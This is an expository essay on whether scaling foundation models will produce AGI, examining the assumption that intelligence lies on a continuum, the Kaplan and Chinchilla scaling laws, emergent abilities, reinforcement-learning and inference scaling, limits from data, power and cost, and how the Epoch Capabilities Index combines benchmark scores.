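# Will Scaling Foundation Models Produce Artificial General Intelligence? The Prediction and Its Assumption That Intelligence Lies on a Continuum

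## The prediction and the assumptions it rests on

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Many leaders of AI companies predict that models like the ones behind ChatGPT will become AGI if developers keep giving them more computing power, data and training. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds this view, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the think tank RAND, treats him as the prime example of a "scaling maximalist". The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reject it. In a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers by AAAI, an AI society, 76% thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss,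 2026).

The prediction concerns foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT runs on one. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a guess at the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A training algorithm compares the guess with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After training on enough text, the network guesses well, and developers can train it further to answer questions or write code.

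Scaling such a model means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute rises with the other two, since a larger network needs more operations for each token and a larger body of text contains more tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, according to Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). That is roughly 300 billion trillion operations.

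AGI is harder to define. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who felt that projects like the chess computer Deep Blue had strayed from the goal of broadly capable machines. Robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and common definitions gradually dropped physical tasks, until AGI came to mean roughly the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions use different tasks and standards, but the rough meaning is enough to state the argument.

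### From Sutton's lesson to Gwern's hypothesis

The idea that computation matters more than ingenuity is older than ChatGPT. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found the same pattern across seventy years of AI research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but then progress stalled and general methods that used far more computation overtook these programs. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of people who had spent years encoding what good players know. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on hand-coded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

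Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan as though the supply were fixed, so they underrate methods that can use more computation. He names two such methods, search and learning.

This is a claim about which methods win. It doesn't imply that one particular general method, predicting human text, will reach human ability, and Sutton seems to doubt that it will. *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, an online summary of a recent interview with Amodei, describes Sutton as sceptical because language models need trillions of tokens, while a person needs far less experience.

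Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, took the further step a year later, after seeing GPT-3. He had expected the gains from size to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not. He was more struck that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. On his explanation, a large network contains a vast number of smaller candidate models. Early in training, the candidates that memorise do best, because memorising is easy. But a table of memorised sums has to grow with every new sum in the data, and on internet-scale text it becomes far too large. At some point the simplest candidate that still predicts the text correctly is one with a procedure for doing arithmetic. If the data contains enough different tasks, the simplest candidate that predicts them all is one with a procedure for learning tasks.

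Gwern drew the scaling hypothesis from this. It holds that intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms "applied to diverse experiences at a (currently) unreachable scale", and that networks keep getting more intelligent as that scale comes within reach. Sutton had compared methods one field at a time, whereas Gwern treats intelligence as a quantity with levels. He borrows a timetable from the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts insect-level systems in the 2010s and the first "sub-human" ones in the 2020s.

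Gwern acknowledges that much of this was conjecture. He says that why large networks generalise is heavily debated, and he leaves open how much each further drop in prediction error improves real-world ability. He also remarks that the standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks on which researchers score models, showed little sign of the change that had impressed him. This makes it harder to justify using benchmark scores to measure intelligence.

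### The argument in four premises

Written out as an argument, the prediction looks like this:

1. More scale reliably improves performance.
2. Performance on many different tasks reflects one underlying quantity, intelligence.
3. Human level is a point on that quantity.
4. Nothing that the point requires is out of scaling's reach.

If all four assumptions are true, enough scaling produces AGI. But they need quite different kinds of support, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the rest.

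Researchers have measured performance improving with scale, but the idea that these improvements reflect a single quantity is an interpretation. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) calls this interpretation realism and describes it as perhaps the most pervasive assumption in the field, one that researchers rely on even when they never state it. The rival interpretation is that a rising average reflects many separately learned skills. In that case, scores could rise on every existing test and still be little evidence of how models would do on untested tasks.

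The premise about human level is also questionable, because people's abilities vary with their upbringing, schooling and available tools, and no one has settled which tasks should count. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison with no fixed reference point.

The argument needs its last premise because intelligence could keep rising with scale and still never reach human level. Suppose that ability on a 100-point scale equals 80 − 40/*n*, where *n* is compute as a multiple of today's. The score is 40 now, 60 with twice the compute, 70 with four times and 75 with eight times. It keeps rising but never reaches 80, so if human level is 90, no amount of compute will be enough. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) claims that the real situation is worse than a low ceiling. It lists twenty-three constraints on general intelligence,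 argues that progress on one does not carry over to the others, and infers that no single computational advance will produce AGI. That inference depends on the constraints being separate, which defenders of scaling dispute. According to Sarma and colleagues, these defenders think the breadth of abilities that appear at scale suggests that current models are learning something general, which would help satisfy many constraints at once.

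A defender can also try to drop the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, grants that intelligence has many dimensions and defines AGI as the stage at which nobody can find a respect in which AI is less capable than people. The prediction can still be made in this form, but it requires more, because scaling has to raise every ability that counts above human level and the premise that nothing is out of reach has to hold for each of them.

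### Three strengths of the continuum assumption

The premises about a single quantity and about human level together form the continuum assumption, which is that there is one scale of intelligence and that today's models are below AGI on it and moving up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, find this assumption in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that the best AI was far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric and might one day reach and pass it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists the assumed continuity between a chess program and a human mind as a fallacy about AI, in a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021).

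The assumption that intelligence lies on a continuum has weaker and stronger versions. In the weakest, any two systems are either equally intelligent or one is more intelligent than the other. Statisticians call this kind of ranking an ordinal scale. A stronger version adds distances, so that it makes sense to call the step from one model to the next twice as large as the step before. Statisticians call this an interval scale. A further claim is that AGI is a definite point on the scale, so that any given system either has reached it or has not.

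Suppose that three models, A, B and C, take the same ten tests, and that on every test A solves 50% of the problems, B 90% and C 99%. Few people would dispute the ranking, but the distances between the models depend on how they are measured. The step from A to B is larger in problems solved, at 40 points compared with 9 from B to C. The step from B to C is larger if we compare failure rates, because A fails five times as often as B, and B fails ten times as often as C. Both measures give the same order, so the order is no reason to prefer either. The order also doesn't determine where AGI begins. An office that wants a passable clerk might put the line below B, while a hospital that needs an error rate below 2% might put it between B and C. A person can therefore accept the ranking and consistently reject the other two claims.

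The models in this example are easy to rank because each one beats the previous one on every test. If one system leads in mathematics and trails in vision, ranking them requires weighting the abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject even a ranking because, for any scheme that combines the abilities into a score, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) still uses the word "continuum", but for a space with many dimensions rather than a single line. On that view, intelligence comes in degrees along all of these dimensions, and a crow, a child and a language model occupy different regions of the space.

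A stronger version of the prediction requires more of this. The bare claim that scaling ends in AGI can be true even if the threshold is blurred. AGI Friday points out that nobody can name the day on which a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, yet at some point it has happened. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. Contracts need a clearer threshold. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that an expert panel must now verify any announcement that it has. This will be difficult, because some scholars described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* argue that current models already qualify.

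Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that talk of exponentially growing intelligence presupposes an ordering of intelligences. Like any prediction about speed, it also presupposes that the distances between them are meaningful. Taking the logarithm of an exponentially growing score turns the curve into a straight line but leaves every system's rank unchanged. "At the present rate" therefore means little until someone has given a reason for using one scale rather than another.

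### What counts as scaling

The word "scaling" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. In the narrow sense, it means using more parameters, data and compute in pretraining, the stage where the model learns to predict text. The broad sense also includes more reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely, and more compute when the model answers, which lets it work through a problem at length.

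Amodei means the broad sense. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he said he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute", which was never about language models in particular. The factors that matter, on this hypothesis, are raw compute, the quantity and quality of the data, the length of training, numerical stability, and a training objective that can be scaled up, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning. His evidence is that scores on mathematics contests rise with reinforcement learning as they did with pretraining, with each multiplication of compute adding a similar gain. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, fairly objected that the pretraining trends were public and held across many orders of magnitude, while no one has published a comparable law for reinforcement learning.

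Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, seems to disagree flatly with Amodei. He dates the "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025 and expects that models another hundred times larger would be better but not transformed, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). They disagree in part because Sutskever thinks progress now depends on new research. But they may also be using "scaling" in different senses, since larger pretraining runs could disappoint even if using more compute in other ways kept improving models. Respondents to the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling "current AI approaches" would be enough may have had either sense in mind.

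The broad sense makes the prediction easier to defend but harder to test. Sarma and colleagues allow their scaling maximalists "incremental architectural improvements along the way", and the line between an incremental improvement and a new approach is unclear. LeCun wants systems that learn abstract representations of the world by observing it, instead of predicting tokens. If a company built such a system, trained it with enormous compute and got AGI, both LeCun and the scaling maximalists could claim to have been right.

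Even with the meaning of "scaling" fixed, Sarma and colleagues separate the question of whether the current trend will continue from the question of whether it leads to AGI. Someone can answer yes to either question and no to the other. A person who expects the supply of good text to run out in a few years may still believe that a thousand times more of it would have produced AGI. Another may expect prediction error to fall smoothly for decades but think the resulting model will predict text superbly without understanding cause and effect. Both expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so further rises do little to decide between them. Sarma and colleagues would instead look at training runs that cost $10 billion or more and ask whether the resulting models can handle tasks unlike their training data, causal inference, and long problems with many steps. They add that designing tests to distinguish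 real generalisation from skilled interpolation is itself an unsolved problem.

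## How scaling improves models, and how long it can continue

### From compute to prediction error

Scaling reliably improves performance, if performance means predicting text. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that typically gave it about 14% would have a loss of about 2.

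A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to a model's size, data or compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, at sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that the loss follows a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as the other factors are not in short supply. In a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor. For parameters, that factor was 0.95. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%, and at that rate halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The network's shape had little effect, even when its ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell roughly in step with loss on the kind the models had trained on. Amodei,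 then at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper.

A pure power law falls towards zero for ever, which cannot be right for text, because nobody could name the next word of an unread novel with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve had to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it yet. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 models:

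L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from a limited number of training tokens. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

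The formula changed how companies used their compute. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. They traced the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters are adjusted at each point in training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

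Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the guess and four to work out the adjustments. Chinchilla, the starting point for this example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³, operations. Increasing both parameters and data tenfold therefore takes a hundred times the compute. The table shows the loss the formula gives, first with the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published and then with corrected ones.

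| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The corrected constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them badly. The original margins of error were also so narrow that achieving them would have required some 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. The correction did not change the main advice. The original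 constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that this ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows because the exponents for parameters and data are almost equal.

With the corrected constants, a hundred times the compute lowers the loss by about 4%. The probability that the model typically assigns to the right token rises from about 14% to 15%, and even unlimited scaling would raise it only to 16%. However, the part of the loss above the floor, which is the only part that training can remove, falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. It is hard to say which figure better describes the improvement without knowing what a model at each level of loss can do.

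The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the relation between compute and performance has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. It also warns that scaling laws are observed patterns and may fail beyond the range researchers have tested.

### From prediction error to abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, so the same fall in loss can come from many different changes in what a model can do. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and the probability a model gives to the right result rises from 1% to 99%. The model has learned to do these calculations almost without error, but its loss falls by only about 0.005, roughly a twentieth of the drop that the corrected formula gives for a hundred times the compute. Slightly better guesses at common words could lower the loss by the same amount without any new ability.

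According to the *International AI Safety Report*, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws. The report takes this as a sign that further scaling may not bring proportional economic value.

Researchers could still extrapolate each ability separately if it improved smoothly along with the loss, but Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities do not. On certain tasks, smaller models performed at about chance, and performance rose sharply beyond a certain scale. The paper called such abilities emergent.

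Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps could result from how researchers score the tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes this as the "mirage" hypothesis. For example, a task might require a ten-token answer and give credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds in 11% of attempts, and at 95% in 60%. The model's accuracy per token has improved steadily, but a chart of perfect answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

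Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. For three tasks where the model writes out an answer, they tried scores that give partial credit, for example for overlapping words, and the jump remained under all of them. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring did not fully explain the jumps.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues questioned whether smoother scores measure the right thing. One such score, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. If each letter is correct equally often, a model that puts 70% on option A and 10% on each of B, C and D for every question averages 1.02. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, which is much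 better, although neither model has learned anything about the questions and both would answer no more accurately than chance.

When Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size, some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a tipping point, which remained even with smoother scores. They therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also reviews the work of Lu and colleagues, who are more skeptical and attribute the supposed jumps to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (GPT-3's unplanned ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt). But in-context learning was itself one of the surprises, so this explains fewer of them than it might seem to.

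Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about many of the charts, but that helps forecasters less than one might hope. A smoother measure is useful only to a forecaster who chose it before the ability appeared and knew what level the ability would require. Researchers find tipping points in the loss by training models past them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes these abilities as hard to predict from smaller models. The scaling laws therefore support a forecast that the next model will predict text better, but only a much looser forecast of what else it will do.

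### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Scaling in the broad sense also includes reinforcement learning. The model usually makes many attempts at the same problem, often one in mathematics or programming where software can check the answer. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Pretraining must therefore first produce a model that succeeds at least occasionally.

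The most systematic public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time on it. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set. The share of attempts that succeeded followed an S-shaped curve:

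success rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, the model has made half its gain at M, three quarters at three times M, and nine tenths at nine times M. Each further tripling of compute adds less than the one before.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted how the model would do at 100,000. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 61%. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer had raised it from 52%, and larger models had higher ceilings too. Some other popular adjustments made training faster but barely changed the ceiling.

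Patel's objection to Amodei, that nobody had published a law for reinforcement learning like the one for pretraining, is therefore slightly too strong. But the published curves cover a much smaller range of compute than those for pretraining, which span a millionfold range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line, on which each doubling of compute adds the same gain. Both fit the existing data almost perfectly. Extrapolations up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning, where training is noisier.

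The two curves also differ in a way that matters to the prediction, since only the S-shaped one levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* notes that the levelling-off usually appears beyond the budget of most training runs. Data from before that stage cannot show how high the ceiling is. A success rate can never exceed 100%, so some levelling-off on a given set of problems is inevitable. For the prediction to hold, models trained on harder problems must keep improving on those as well.

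The remaining way to scale is to use more compute when the model answers. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, so it can check its work for mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI released o1, its first model of this kind, in 2024. The company's charts plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, against the logarithm of compute. Increasing compute a hundredfold at answer time raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

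### Whether the returns justify the cost

The philosopher Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, drew a pessimistic conclusion from these charts in October 2025. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times. Later OpenAI data on the successor model, o3, were consistent with this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000 times.

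Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each new GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times the compute of the previous one. Existing estimates suggest that matching the improvement from one generation to the next takes about a thousand times more answer-time compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as answer-time compute, the same improvement takes about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

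The early gains from scaling reinforcement learning were cheap only because companies began with so little of it. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it trained R1-Zero. When the share is that small, multiplying it by ten adds little to the total cost of training. Once the two stages cost the same, multiplying reinforcement learning by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord guessed that there was room for about one tenfold increase before that point and perhaps one more after it.

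That would leave longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into ability, and companies pay for that reasoning every time someone uses the model. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raises the same worry about the growing length of tasks that AI agents can finish. If agents can do longer tasks only at a steeply higher price, the trend in task length makes affordable agents seem closer than they are.

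Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of this but argues that the burden may not last, because the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, there is little data on reinforcement learning, and the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. Ord's example was a reasoning model that wrote about 30 times as much text as its predecessor. If prices fell tenfold each year, they would offset that extra cost in about 18 months.

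The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested the worry about agents more directly. It compared the cost of using a model with the cost of hiring a person for the same task, using tasks of the length at which each model succeeds half the time. The ratio of model cost to human cost had not risen from one frontier model to the next. When Redwood limited spending to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could handle still doubled about every three months.

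These findings do not refute all of Ord's argument. He asks how much adding compute helps when the method stays the same, whereas Redwood's figures include every improvement in method between one model and the next. Progress can be fast and cheap even if adding compute alone helps little. Ord's numbers are uncertain, however, because they come from a few company charts, some with the figures removed from the compute axis, and mostly from one mathematics contest. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about any such slope, which depends partly on how the difficulty of the questions varies within a benchmark, something designers seldom choose deliberately.

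Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, disputes the value of size itself. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), an essay on regulation. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relation between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, notes that Hooker found a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker attributes this to techniques that add little training compute, such as instruction fine-tuning and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. She also objects that scaling laws reliably predict only the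 pretraining loss, and that many abilities improve irregularly with scale.

Her examples show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to quality, as Chinchilla's results had already suggested. They are weaker evidence about compute, because a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so even the 8-billion-parameter version took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model for much longer, because each answer then costs less.

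A new small model and an old large one differ in training method as well as size, so comparing them can't show whether size still helps. When Khatri and colleagues compared models trained with the same method, the larger model did better. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile Hooker's observations with continued scaling. The power law does have diminishing returns, but progress has continued because each operation has become cheaper or more effective. On this view, Hooker's techniques are a large part of why scaling continues. Her argument still counts against the idea that companies could stop inventing and just buy more computers.

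In June 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against extrapolating from past scaling trends. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, they argued, but users care about new abilities, and no law governs when those appear. If models can learn only tasks that their training data contains, they will stop gaining abilities once more data adds no new tasks, and this could not be predicted from the earlier trend. Processor clock speeds and airliner speeds both rose for decades and then levelled off, largely because further increases stopped being worth the money.

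The argument about loss and abilities holds up well, given how the dispute over emergence turned out. The suggestion that models do little beyond their training data looks weaker than it did. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and candidate solutions to other open problems. Since nobody had found the proof before, it cannot have been in the training data. A sceptic can answer that the data contained many other proofs, and that proving theorems is one of the tasks where software can check the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves expected training on self-generated data to work in such areas but to be much harder to extend to open-ended tasks.

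Narayanan and Kapoor were also more cautious about timing than their tone suggested. In June 2024, they thought scaling might continue for a couple more orders of magnitude, or not at all. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate it has increased a little more than tenfold since then. Willison (2024) recounts that later in 2024, after two years without a convincing leap beyond GPT-4 from the leading AI companies, many observers concluded that scaling had stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Benedikt Ströbl in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

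### Data, power and money

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Nearly all of that growth comes from hardware spending, which grew about 2.5-fold a year, and compute per dollar, which grew about 1.5-fold. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying the three rates gives roughly tenfold yearly growth in what they call effective compute. They think this could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, though they allow that progress might equally reach its limits by then.

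The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* projects that the largest training system of 2028 will cost about $140 billion and be able to train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, some 85,000 times as many as Chinchilla used. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model would have about 20 trillion parameters and need about 400 trillion tokens of training text, nearly 30 times as many as Llama 3.

There is no obvious place to find that much. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that transcribing all 150 billion minutes of video on YouTube, one of the largest untapped sources, would yield much less text than Llama 3 had already used. Most of the footage has little usable speech. Companies can train on the same text again, but a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. Genewein and colleagues expect that models could instead learn from data they generate themselves, by acting in simulations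 and in the real world. This would replace pretraining on human text with something closer to reinforcement learning, whose returns researchers understand less well.

Even with enough text, it is unclear what such a run would gain. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 1.84, against a floor of 1.82, but Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the gap. The formula is also based on models of up to about 16 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of the size in question. It therefore cannot be used to determine how close to the floor a 2028 model would be.

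The world's electricity supply would rule out the most extreme scaling. Ord calculated that using a million times the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, would take about five years of the world's entire electricity production. On the same assumptions, a thousandfold increase would take about half a percent of one year's production. That is an enormous amount for one model, but companies could conceivably supply it, and more efficient chips would reduce it. The practical difficulty at that scale is likely to be the time and money needed to build the power supply and data centres.

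Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding on a project and getting it running. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing about 2.2 times a year. That trend would give it a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. These figures are for a company's total compute. Its training runs could still grow by as much as five times a year for a while if it devoted a larger share of its machines to each new run, but only until a run used all of them.

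More efficient use of existing machines reduces the need for new ones. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. These figures imply that each unit of compute supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Money looks like the first limit on scaling in the broad sense, although a shortage of new human text will probably limit pretraining earlier. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training system will cost $770 billion by 2030 if the trend continues, and doubts that anyone will pay this unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once funding stops rising, training compute would grow only as hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. Repeating the increase of the six years from 2022 to 2028 would then take 22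 years.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that compute may stop growing exponentially if the revenue from scaling doesn't grow fast enough. Unlike the other limits, this one depends on what the models can do, because investors will pay for a larger model if they see the current one doing valuable work, but a lower loss alone may not persuade them.

If algorithms kept improving, a halt in funding would also slow progress less than the hardware figures alone suggest. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, better hardware and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, compared with about ten now. But researchers usually find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If some improvements prove useful only at very large scale, a company that could no longer afford larger runs would find fewer of them.

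## How many abilities are turned into one number

A model's prediction error gives little idea of what the model can do, so researchers track progress with benchmarks. Each benchmark can separate models only within a limited range of ability, because weaker models all score near 0% and stronger ones all score near 100%. New models often pass through that range within months. To compare models from GPT-4 to those of late 2026 on one scale, researchers need to either combine many tests or find a unit that all the tests share. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines tests. The time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses minutes as the shared unit.

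### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind the index. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every test. They then assumed that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

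score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrower range of capability.

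Ho and colleagues knew only the scores, so they had to estimate everything else from them. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests they took. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, and a new model scores 73% on a hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. With slopes of 1, the third model is two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard test, so the tests are three units apart. The old model is level with the easy test and the new model is one unit above the hard test, so the new model is four units above the old one.

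The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The model's predictions stay the same if 5 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. These two values fix the scale for all the others. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a value on the index.

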